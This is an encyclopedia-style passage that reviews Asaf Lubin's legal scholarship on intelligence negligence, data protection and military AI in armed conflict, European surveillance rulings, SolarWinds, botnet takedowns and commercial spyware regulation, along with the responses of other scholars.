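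NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a clear example, whether or not one agrees with Lubin's remedy. The CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav military supply office. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to pursue senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. The committee did not examine that agency's conduct in depth.

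Lubin's title adapts the "reasonable person" of negligence law, a standard he teaches in torts. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful person would have done in the defendant's position. For an intelligence agency, the equivalent questions might be whether analysts checked the age of their maps, looked for a second source and told the commander about their doubts. An agency could meet this standard and still be wrong, so a state would not be liable for every mistake.

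The standard would be difficult to apply because outsiders would need an agency's files to know what it had checked, and governments rarely release them. It is also unclear what a careful agency would look like, since a rich state has satellites and thousands of analysts while a poor one may have only a few informants. A standard based on what was feasible for each state would excuse the poor state's errors, but a uniform one would require more than that state can do. A new standard may not be needed to hold the state itself responsible, because international law already attributes the acts of all official bodies, including spy agencies, to the state. A standard of care would help with the harder task of proving that a duty existed and that the agency breached it.

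The Lieber Society on the Law of Armed Conflict gave the article its 2022 Richard R. Baxter prize, and the selection committee called the area important and under-researched. Lubin has continued the argument in a chapter on state responsibility for "negligent intelligence", which his Hamilton Lugar profile still listed as forthcoming in January 2026.

### Personal data and AI in war

Military information can harm civilians in ways other than targeting. In 2022 Lubin and Buchan edited *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia that also sponsored the Tallinn Manual. They presented the book at the American Red Cross and a US Defense Department legal institute.

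Data protection law governs how organisations collect, store and share information about people. Most of it was written for peacetime, and the treaties on war contain little about information. In his own chapter, Lubin examines whether data protection law binds international organisations, using the International Committee of the Red Cross as his case study. The Red Cross keeps records on prisoners, missing people and separated families, which an armed group could use to find its enemies. In January 2022 the organisation disclosed that hackers had accessed the data of more than 515,000 people.

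For armies, Lubin draws on the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires that "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population" in military operations. He linked this duty to data protection in a 2023 book chapter, and then to AI in an essay called *Algorithms of Care*, which his CV listed as forthcoming in 2024.

The duty of constant care is attractive because it is broad. The protocol's detailed precautions concern attacks, but this duty applies to military operations in general and has no fixed starting point. Suppose an army trains a system to recommend targets from the telephone records of a whole city. Most people in those records will never be near a strike, so the rules on attacks do not protect them. The duty of constant care could apply while the army is still gathering the data, and could require it to limit what it collects, correct errors and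 secure the files against theft.

How far this argument goes depends on two questions of interpretation. The first is whether gathering data is a military operation. It probably is when a combat unit collects data to prepare a strike, but the case is weaker for a civilian agency that has watched the same population for years. The second is what "spare" means. Negotiators in the 1970s were thinking of death, injury and destruction, and many military lawyers would hesitate to add a loss of privacy. The argument is strongest where bad data leads to physical harm, as when a system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and weakest where the only harm is a loss of privacy.

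In 2024 Lubin and Omar Yousef Shehabi published *Algorithms of War: Military AI and the War in Gaza* on *Articles of War*, a website of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. It was part of a symposium on the conflict between Israel and Hamas. His chapter *Big Data and the Future of Belligerency* applies the rights to privacy and data protection to AI in wartime. He has also written with Ziad Al Achkar and Robert Grace on AI and people displaced by armed conflict, for a handbook planned for 2025.

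### Technology companies

Lubin's other recent subject is the responsibility of the companies that make and run these systems. In December 2024 he published a piece on product liability for software. Product liability often lets an injured person recover from a manufacturer by showing that the product was defective, without proving carelessness, so it matters whether software counts as a "product". Lubin pointed out that American states define the word inconsistently, and he contrasted the American approach with that of the European Union, whose 2024 directive expressly includes software. A software maker could therefore face different claims over the same defect depending on where the harm occurred.

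In a chapter on criminal law, Lubin and William Marks consider whether technology companies can be *Schreibtischtäter*, a German word for people who take part in atrocities from behind a desk. The comparison is difficult because the desk officials in the original cases generally knew what their paperwork was for, whereas a platform may spread incitement through a system that treats it like any other popular post. Criminal liability would have to depend on what the company's managers knew and what they did once they knew.

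In a 2023 article he examined collective data rights, a proposed remedy for corporate power that would let groups as well as individuals control information about themselves. He warned that these rights are also open to abuse. Since 2024 he has had a commercial tie to this field as academic partner of Cytactic, a Tel Aviv company that helps businesses manage cyberattacks.

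## Commentary in Just Security and Lawfare

Just Security, an online forum on national security, foreign policy and rights, lists Lubin as a guest author. Lawfare, which the Lawfare Institute publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, covers similar subjects. It published his co-written article on the Five Eyes records in 2018, and by November 2026 he was also a contributing editor there. Officials, government lawyers, academics and journalists read both outlets, which can publish within days of an event. Several of his pieces drew direct replies, including from a retired US Air Force general and a Microsoft manager.

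### European surveillance laws and the Strasbourg court

In January 2017, during his year at Privacy International, Lubin reviewed new British, German and French laws in *A New Era of Mass Surveillance is Emerging Across Europe*, published in Just Security. All three allowed bulk interception, the collection of communications in large volumes without first naming a target. He argued that politicians who had condemned the NSA after Edward Snowden's leaks were now copying it.

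His main complaint was weak oversight. Under Britain's "double lock", a minister issues a bulk warrant and a judicial commissioner must review it before it takes effect. Lubin thought the commissioners could do little, because the law limited what they could examine and agencies could word their requests very broadly. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service could order the collection of personal data to find useful search terms and networks, without approval from a minister or judge. The service then had to delete the data within two or four weeks, depending on the purpose.

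Lubin accepted some of the grounds for surveillance, such as preventing terrorism or serious crime, as specific enough. He objected to catch-all grounds such as "national security" in the British law and foreign policy interests in the German and French laws. He also noted that Germany banned economic espionage, while France expressly permitted surveillance for "economic, industrial, and scientific interests". The French law is open state practice against his later claim in *The Liberty to Spy* that a state may not spy to advance corporate interests.

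He expected the European Court of Human Rights to rule on such laws. Centrum för rättvisa, a public-interest law firm in Stockholm, had challenged Sweden's system in 2008, and in June 2018 a chamber of the court upheld the Swedish law. The country's signals intelligence agency could tap cables that crossed the border, with permits from a special court that had never held a public hearing.

Lubin's *Legitimizing Foreign Mass Surveillance in the European Court of Human Rights*, published in Just Security that August, criticised the judgment. The court had ruled out "exploratory or general surveillance" in the 1970s, but it now let the agency intercept messages just to study the traffic and develop its technology. In Lubin's reading, it also held that storing raw material did not interfere with privacy until somebody processed it. It excused the lack of a rule requiring the agency to end a mission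 that was no longer necessary. It admitted that the rules on sharing intelligence with other countries were vague, but relied on oversight bodies to prevent abuse. It also seemed ready to drop the requirement to notify people after surveillance had ended.

Lubin was in a difficult position because he had argued earlier that year that foreign surveillance needed its own rules. He acknowledged that the court had adopted this approach but thought it had discarded too many safeguards, comparing it to "an elephant in a china shop". His criticism is strongest on intelligence sharing, where the court itself had identified the danger, and weaker on exploratory interception, because his own standard includes temporary bulk warrants for testing cables.

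The Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, reversed the result on 25 May 2021. It found a violation of the right to privacy by 15 votes to 2, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and its agency did not have to consider individuals' privacy before sending intelligence abroad. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, lists the lack of effective review after the event as a third failing.

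The ruling supported Lubin on intelligence sharing and, in part, on remedies, but the court did not condemn bulk interception itself. In *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)*, a note on the British case decided the same day, Lubin (2022) wrote that both judgments reaffirmed that such programmes do not automatically breach the European Convention on Human Rights.

Scholars continue to criticise the 2021 judgments for this reason. Duroy and Scheinin argue in *National Security as Exception* (2026) that the court has turned national security from a possible justification for limiting the right to privacy into an exception to it. The Grand Chamber set an eight-part test of whether domestic law covers matters such as authorisation, storage, sharing and supervision. A state with the right rules on paper can pass without proving that bulk interception works or that its benefits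 outweigh the intrusion.

Duroy and Scheinin re-examine six British success stories from a 2015 official review and conclude that in at least four, investigators used bulk data to follow up an existing suspicion. This is good evidence against the claim that bulk interception finds unknown threats, though the published accounts are short and censored. Duroy and Scheinin are more hopeful about *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment in which the court treated part of privacy as inviolable, but they worry that it will apply this standard only to states it distrusts. They would forbid suspicionless surveillance of a person's most private communications, which goes further than Lubin, who would regulate bulk interception.

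### Israeli strikes in Syria

In April 2017 the United States bombed a Syrian airbase after a chemical attack, and international lawyers published dozens of analyses. In a Just Security post the next month, Lubin wrote that he had found only one legal analysis of Israel's strikes in Syria, and asked why there were so few. Israel had reportedly carried out at least 17 strikes there since the civil war began, many of them on weapons bound for Hezbollah.

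Lubin set out the arguments Israel might make for the strikes and thought them weak. Israel could say it was still at war, but the last prolonged fighting had been in 1974 with Syria and in 2006 with Hezbollah in Lebanon. It could claim self-defence against a future attack, or a right to enforce Security Council resolutions on disarming Hezbollah. He criticised Israel for refusing to confirm or deny the strikes, and his colleagues for treating American practice as the only practice that shapes the law.

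Charles Dunlap, a retired general, replied in Just Security's *On Israeli Airstrikes in Syria* that the strikes were lawful. He argued that Israel may have had its last clear chance to destroy the weapons before Hezbollah moved them into populated areas, and that the lack of debate suggested most states accepted this. He also defended Israel's secrecy as a way of avoiding confrontation. Kevin Jon Heller, in Opinio Juris' *Charlie Dunlap’s Defence of Israel’s Attacks on Hezbollah in Syria* (2017), called Lubin's post "compelling" and disputed Dunlap's reading of self-defence. A further reply, Opinio Juris' *An Alternative Justification for Israel’s Attacks on Hezbollah in Syria* (2017), looked for a different legal basis for the strikes.

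Dunlap's answer partly confirms Lubin's complaint, because Dunlap had to guess Israel's legal theory. Silence among scholars is also poor evidence of what states accept, and Syria had protested repeatedly. But Lubin's demand for openness is hard to reconcile with his view that "shallow" secrets can shape customary law. The best way to make the two consistent is to treat military force as a special case, since the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. A later Just Security post, *Recent Israeli Strikes on Syria*, repeated Lubin's observation and judged the strikes "on very thin legal ice".

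### The SolarWinds essay

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. In 2020 hackers, whom the United States later identified as working for Russia, hid malicious code in an Orion update. More than 17,000 customers may have installed the update. The code gave the hackers a way into each network, and they spied further on a smaller number of organisations. The victims included the US Treasury, State and Energy departments.

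Lubin published *SolarWinds as a Constitutive Moment* in Just Security on 23 December 2020, shortly after the hack became public. He took two ideas from other scholars. A "focusing event" is a sudden disaster that draws attention to a danger, and a "constitutive moment" is a period in which societies set new rules and build new institutions. He hoped to turn the hack from a focusing event into a constitutive moment.

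He thought the old tolerance of spying could not last, for three reasons. Espionage used to be slow, dangerous and expensive, which limited the damage, but hackers can now repeat an operation on a huge scale. Digital systems are so closely connected that one corrupted update can reach thousands of organisations. Talks on rules for cyberspace had also stalled, and he thought this was partly because hacking to steal information and hacking to cause damage begin in the same way, so governments cannot regulate one without regulating the other.

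Lubin also pointed to earlier scandals. The discovery of American U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in 1960 preceded the arms control treaties that protected reconnaissance, and French and British interrogation abuses preceded the UN convention against torture. Snowden's leaks led to new court rulings on surveillance. These examples show that scandal can contribute to new law, but slowly. The arms control treaties came twelve years after the U-2 incident, and the torture convention dates from 1984, decades after the Algerian war.

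He made four proposals for a new agenda:

- Lawyers should recognise that intelligence can stabilise relations between states and that states have a liberty to spy. Lubin thought governments with large agencies would not join the discussion otherwise.
- States should agree on when they may spy and by what means. They could ban spying in support of genocide or conquest, and the theft of intellectual property. They could also ban methods that destroy public trust in something essential, such as vaccines or software updates.
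- They should build specialised rules from existing practice, including the European court's requirements of necessity, proportionality, independent review and remedies. The United States should lead by example.
- The discussion should include critics of intelligence agencies, especially from the Global South, and scholars of race, gender and colonialism. Lubin expected both the agencies and human rights activists to find this difficult.

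The second proposal is the most useful, because it distinguishes SolarWinds from ordinary espionage without assuming that states will stop spying. Russia could have had a lawful reason to spy on the US Treasury and still have chosen an unlawful method. But Lubin presented the ban on tampering with updates as something states could agree to, and did not show that it already bound Russia. The third proposal also relies on the court that he had accused two years earlier of weakening its safeguards.

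### Whether the SolarWinds hack was lawful

Two later articles in the *European Journal of International Law* reached opposite conclusions about whether the hack was legal under existing law. In *Not Illegal* (2022), the American law professor Kristen Eichensehr considered the rules on force, intervention, sovereignty, due diligence and human rights, and found that the hack had probably broken no rule. She also noted that the United States had denounced the hack and imposed sanctions on Russia without calling the hack a breach of international law.

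Coco, Dias and van Benthem (2022) thought in *Illegal* that the hack had probably broken most of the rules they examined. They argued that the attackers violated US sovereignty by gaining remote control over systems that departments used for government functions. Victims also had to reinstall software, which some of the Tallinn Manual experts would treat as enough loss of function to violate sovereignty. The hack may also have been an unlawful intervention, since it forced the United States to change its spending and security priorities. Even if Russia's government had not carried it out, Russia may have failed in a duty to stop serious harm coming from its territory.

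Eichensehr has the better case on the law as it stood. Orion kept working after the hack, so Coco and colleagues can claim a loss of function only by counting security as one of its functions. By that reasoning, almost any successful intrusion would qualify. Their argument about intervention has a similar problem, because a government that discovers a spy nearly always spends money on better defences. Their privacy argument is stronger, since the hackers probably reached personal data as well as state secrets, but it depends on how far human rights duties extend beyond a state's borders.

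Coco and colleagues cite Lubin's essay among early commentary that, they say, mostly found the hack legitimate or lawful. This describes his view poorly, because he expressly said that a liberty to spy need not legitimise such operations. Both articles take the piecemeal approach that he rejects. Their disagreement supports his complaint that general international law gives uncertain answers, although his own principles would also leave much open to dispute.

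The American response to a Chinese balloon in 2023 is harder for Lubin's theory to explain. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the balloon had violated US sovereignty and international law. In *Spies, Balloons, and International Law*, a Just Security podcast interview, Lubin attributed the accusation to "political uproar and performance" and recalled that President Eisenhower had defended the U-2 flights as distasteful but necessary. Under his theory, China was free to spy for national security and the United States was free to shoot the balloon down. But the United States made a legal accusation over the balloon that it had not made over SolarWinds, which suggests that governments still treat physical entry into their airspace differently from hacking.

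### Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of computers and other devices that criminals have infected and control remotely, often without the owners' knowledge. They use it to send spam, spread malicious software or overwhelm websites with traffic. Microsoft has fought botnets through the civil courts since 2010, and in 2021 senators proposed a bill to give federal prosecutors wider powers to do the same.

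Lubin and his Indiana colleague João Marinotti opposed the bill in Lawfare in *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (2021). They described Microsoft's action in 2020 against TrickBot, a botnet of about 61,000 devices that criminals used to steal bank details and install ransomware. Microsoft sued the unidentified hackers and obtained a temporary restraining order. Since the hackers were unlikely to obey, the court directed the order at the companies whose servers they were using and told those companies to disable the servers.

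The two authors objected that Microsoft used temporary orders, which courts developed to protect both sides until a trial, to win the whole case at the start. They also objected that judges heard only from Microsoft and lacked the expertise to check its lists of internet addresses, and that Congress had left a matter of public policy to a private company and individual courts.

Lubin and Marinotti's best evidence concerned harm to bystanders. In 2014 an operation against a botnet of 18,000 devices cut off nearly five million innocent web subdomains. Yet courts had required Microsoft to put up only $50,000 to $250,000 as security against wrongful damage. They proposed a statute listing what judges must consider, such as a botnet's size, earlier attempts to remove it and the risk to third parties. They also wanted independent expert advice for the court, a chance for hosting companies to speak,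 and regular reports on whether takedowns worked.

Amy Hogan-Burney, a general manager in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and George Ramsey, a technology litigator, defended the practice in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023). They replied that courts have always adapted injunctions to new problems, and that victims cannot wait years for better institutions. Microsoft tries to find and notify the defendants, and can seek a final default judgment if nobody appears. They blamed the 2014 outage on a technical error and said the company had since improved its planning.

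This answers the complaint about temporary orders fairly well, but it does not solve the problem of one-sided hearings. Criminals who ignore an email will not challenge Microsoft's evidence, and the owners of innocent websites may not know about the case. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey also treat their critics as wanting takedowns to stop until an ideal system exists, but most of the reforms in the 2021 article could operate within ordinary court proceedings.

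The government still relies on case-by-case takedowns. Many Justice Department operations use search and seizure warrants, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2024 overview, *Disrupting Botnets*. In 2026 US authorities seized domains and servers behind four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, as TechNadu's *4 Major Botnets Dismantled* reports. Officials want a fast remedy because botnets can grow this large, but at that scale a badly drafted order could also affect many bystanders.

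### Commercial spyware

Commercial spyware is software that private companies sell, mainly to governments, for secretly breaking into phones and computers. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which can give its operator unlimited access to the data on a phone. Police can use such tools against terrorists and child abusers, but governments have also used them against journalists, lawyers and dissidents.

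In *Regulating Commercial Spyware* (2023), a research paper for Lawfare, Lubin argued against the global moratorium that UN experts and campaigners wanted. He thought a ban would be impractical and dangerous to public safety, because encryption increasingly prevents investigators from intercepting messages in the ordinary way. He acknowledged conversations with colleagues at the US State Department and NSO Group, among others.

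Lubin acknowledged the abuses of spyware. One of his examples was Paul Rusesabagina, a Rwandan dissident living in Texas. A Rwandan agent used data from Rusesabagina's phone to lure him to Dubai, where he was kidnapped and taken to Kigali. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Lubin also pointed to abuses outside dictatorships, citing a European Parliament inquiry that found EU governments had used spyware on their own citizens for political purposes and to cover up corruption.

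He reviewed five existing responses: self-regulation by the industry, government sanctions, lawsuits by victims, bans, and international cooperation. Sanctions had some effect. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group on a trade blacklist, and a researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates spyware, later told Congress that the value of the company's debt had dropped sharply. But Lubin thought none of these measures was enough alone.

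His alternative was a Commercial Spyware Accreditation System, a binding international framework that would set standards for the industry. It would involve companies and civil society as well as governments, and like-minded states could adopt parts of it gradually. He thought the timing was good because the United States and about two dozen other countries had adopted a code of conduct on spyware in March 2023, and he hoped his plan would help them develop it, according to *Regulating Commercial Spyware*, his summary of the paper in Lawfare. He has also written an academic article about the spyware trade, *Selling Surveillance*.

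In the plan, as in his work on espionage, Lubin reasons that governments will not give up a useful tool, so lawyers should set conditions for its use. The main difficulty is that governments would have to police a market they sustain. A separate Lawfare article points out that states buy spyware, host the companies that make it and regulate both the companies and themselves. A Lawfare response to Lubin's paper observes that the governments that joined the United States in condemning misuse lagged behind it in acting on their promises.

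A rival proposal in Just Security would control the companies by placing compulsory duties on states, through a treaty or similar laws in many countries. Accreditation might attract governments that would refuse such duties, and could reward responsible sellers. But a seller's good record does not prevent a police force from misusing a lawful product, so accreditation would work only if it also bound the buyers.
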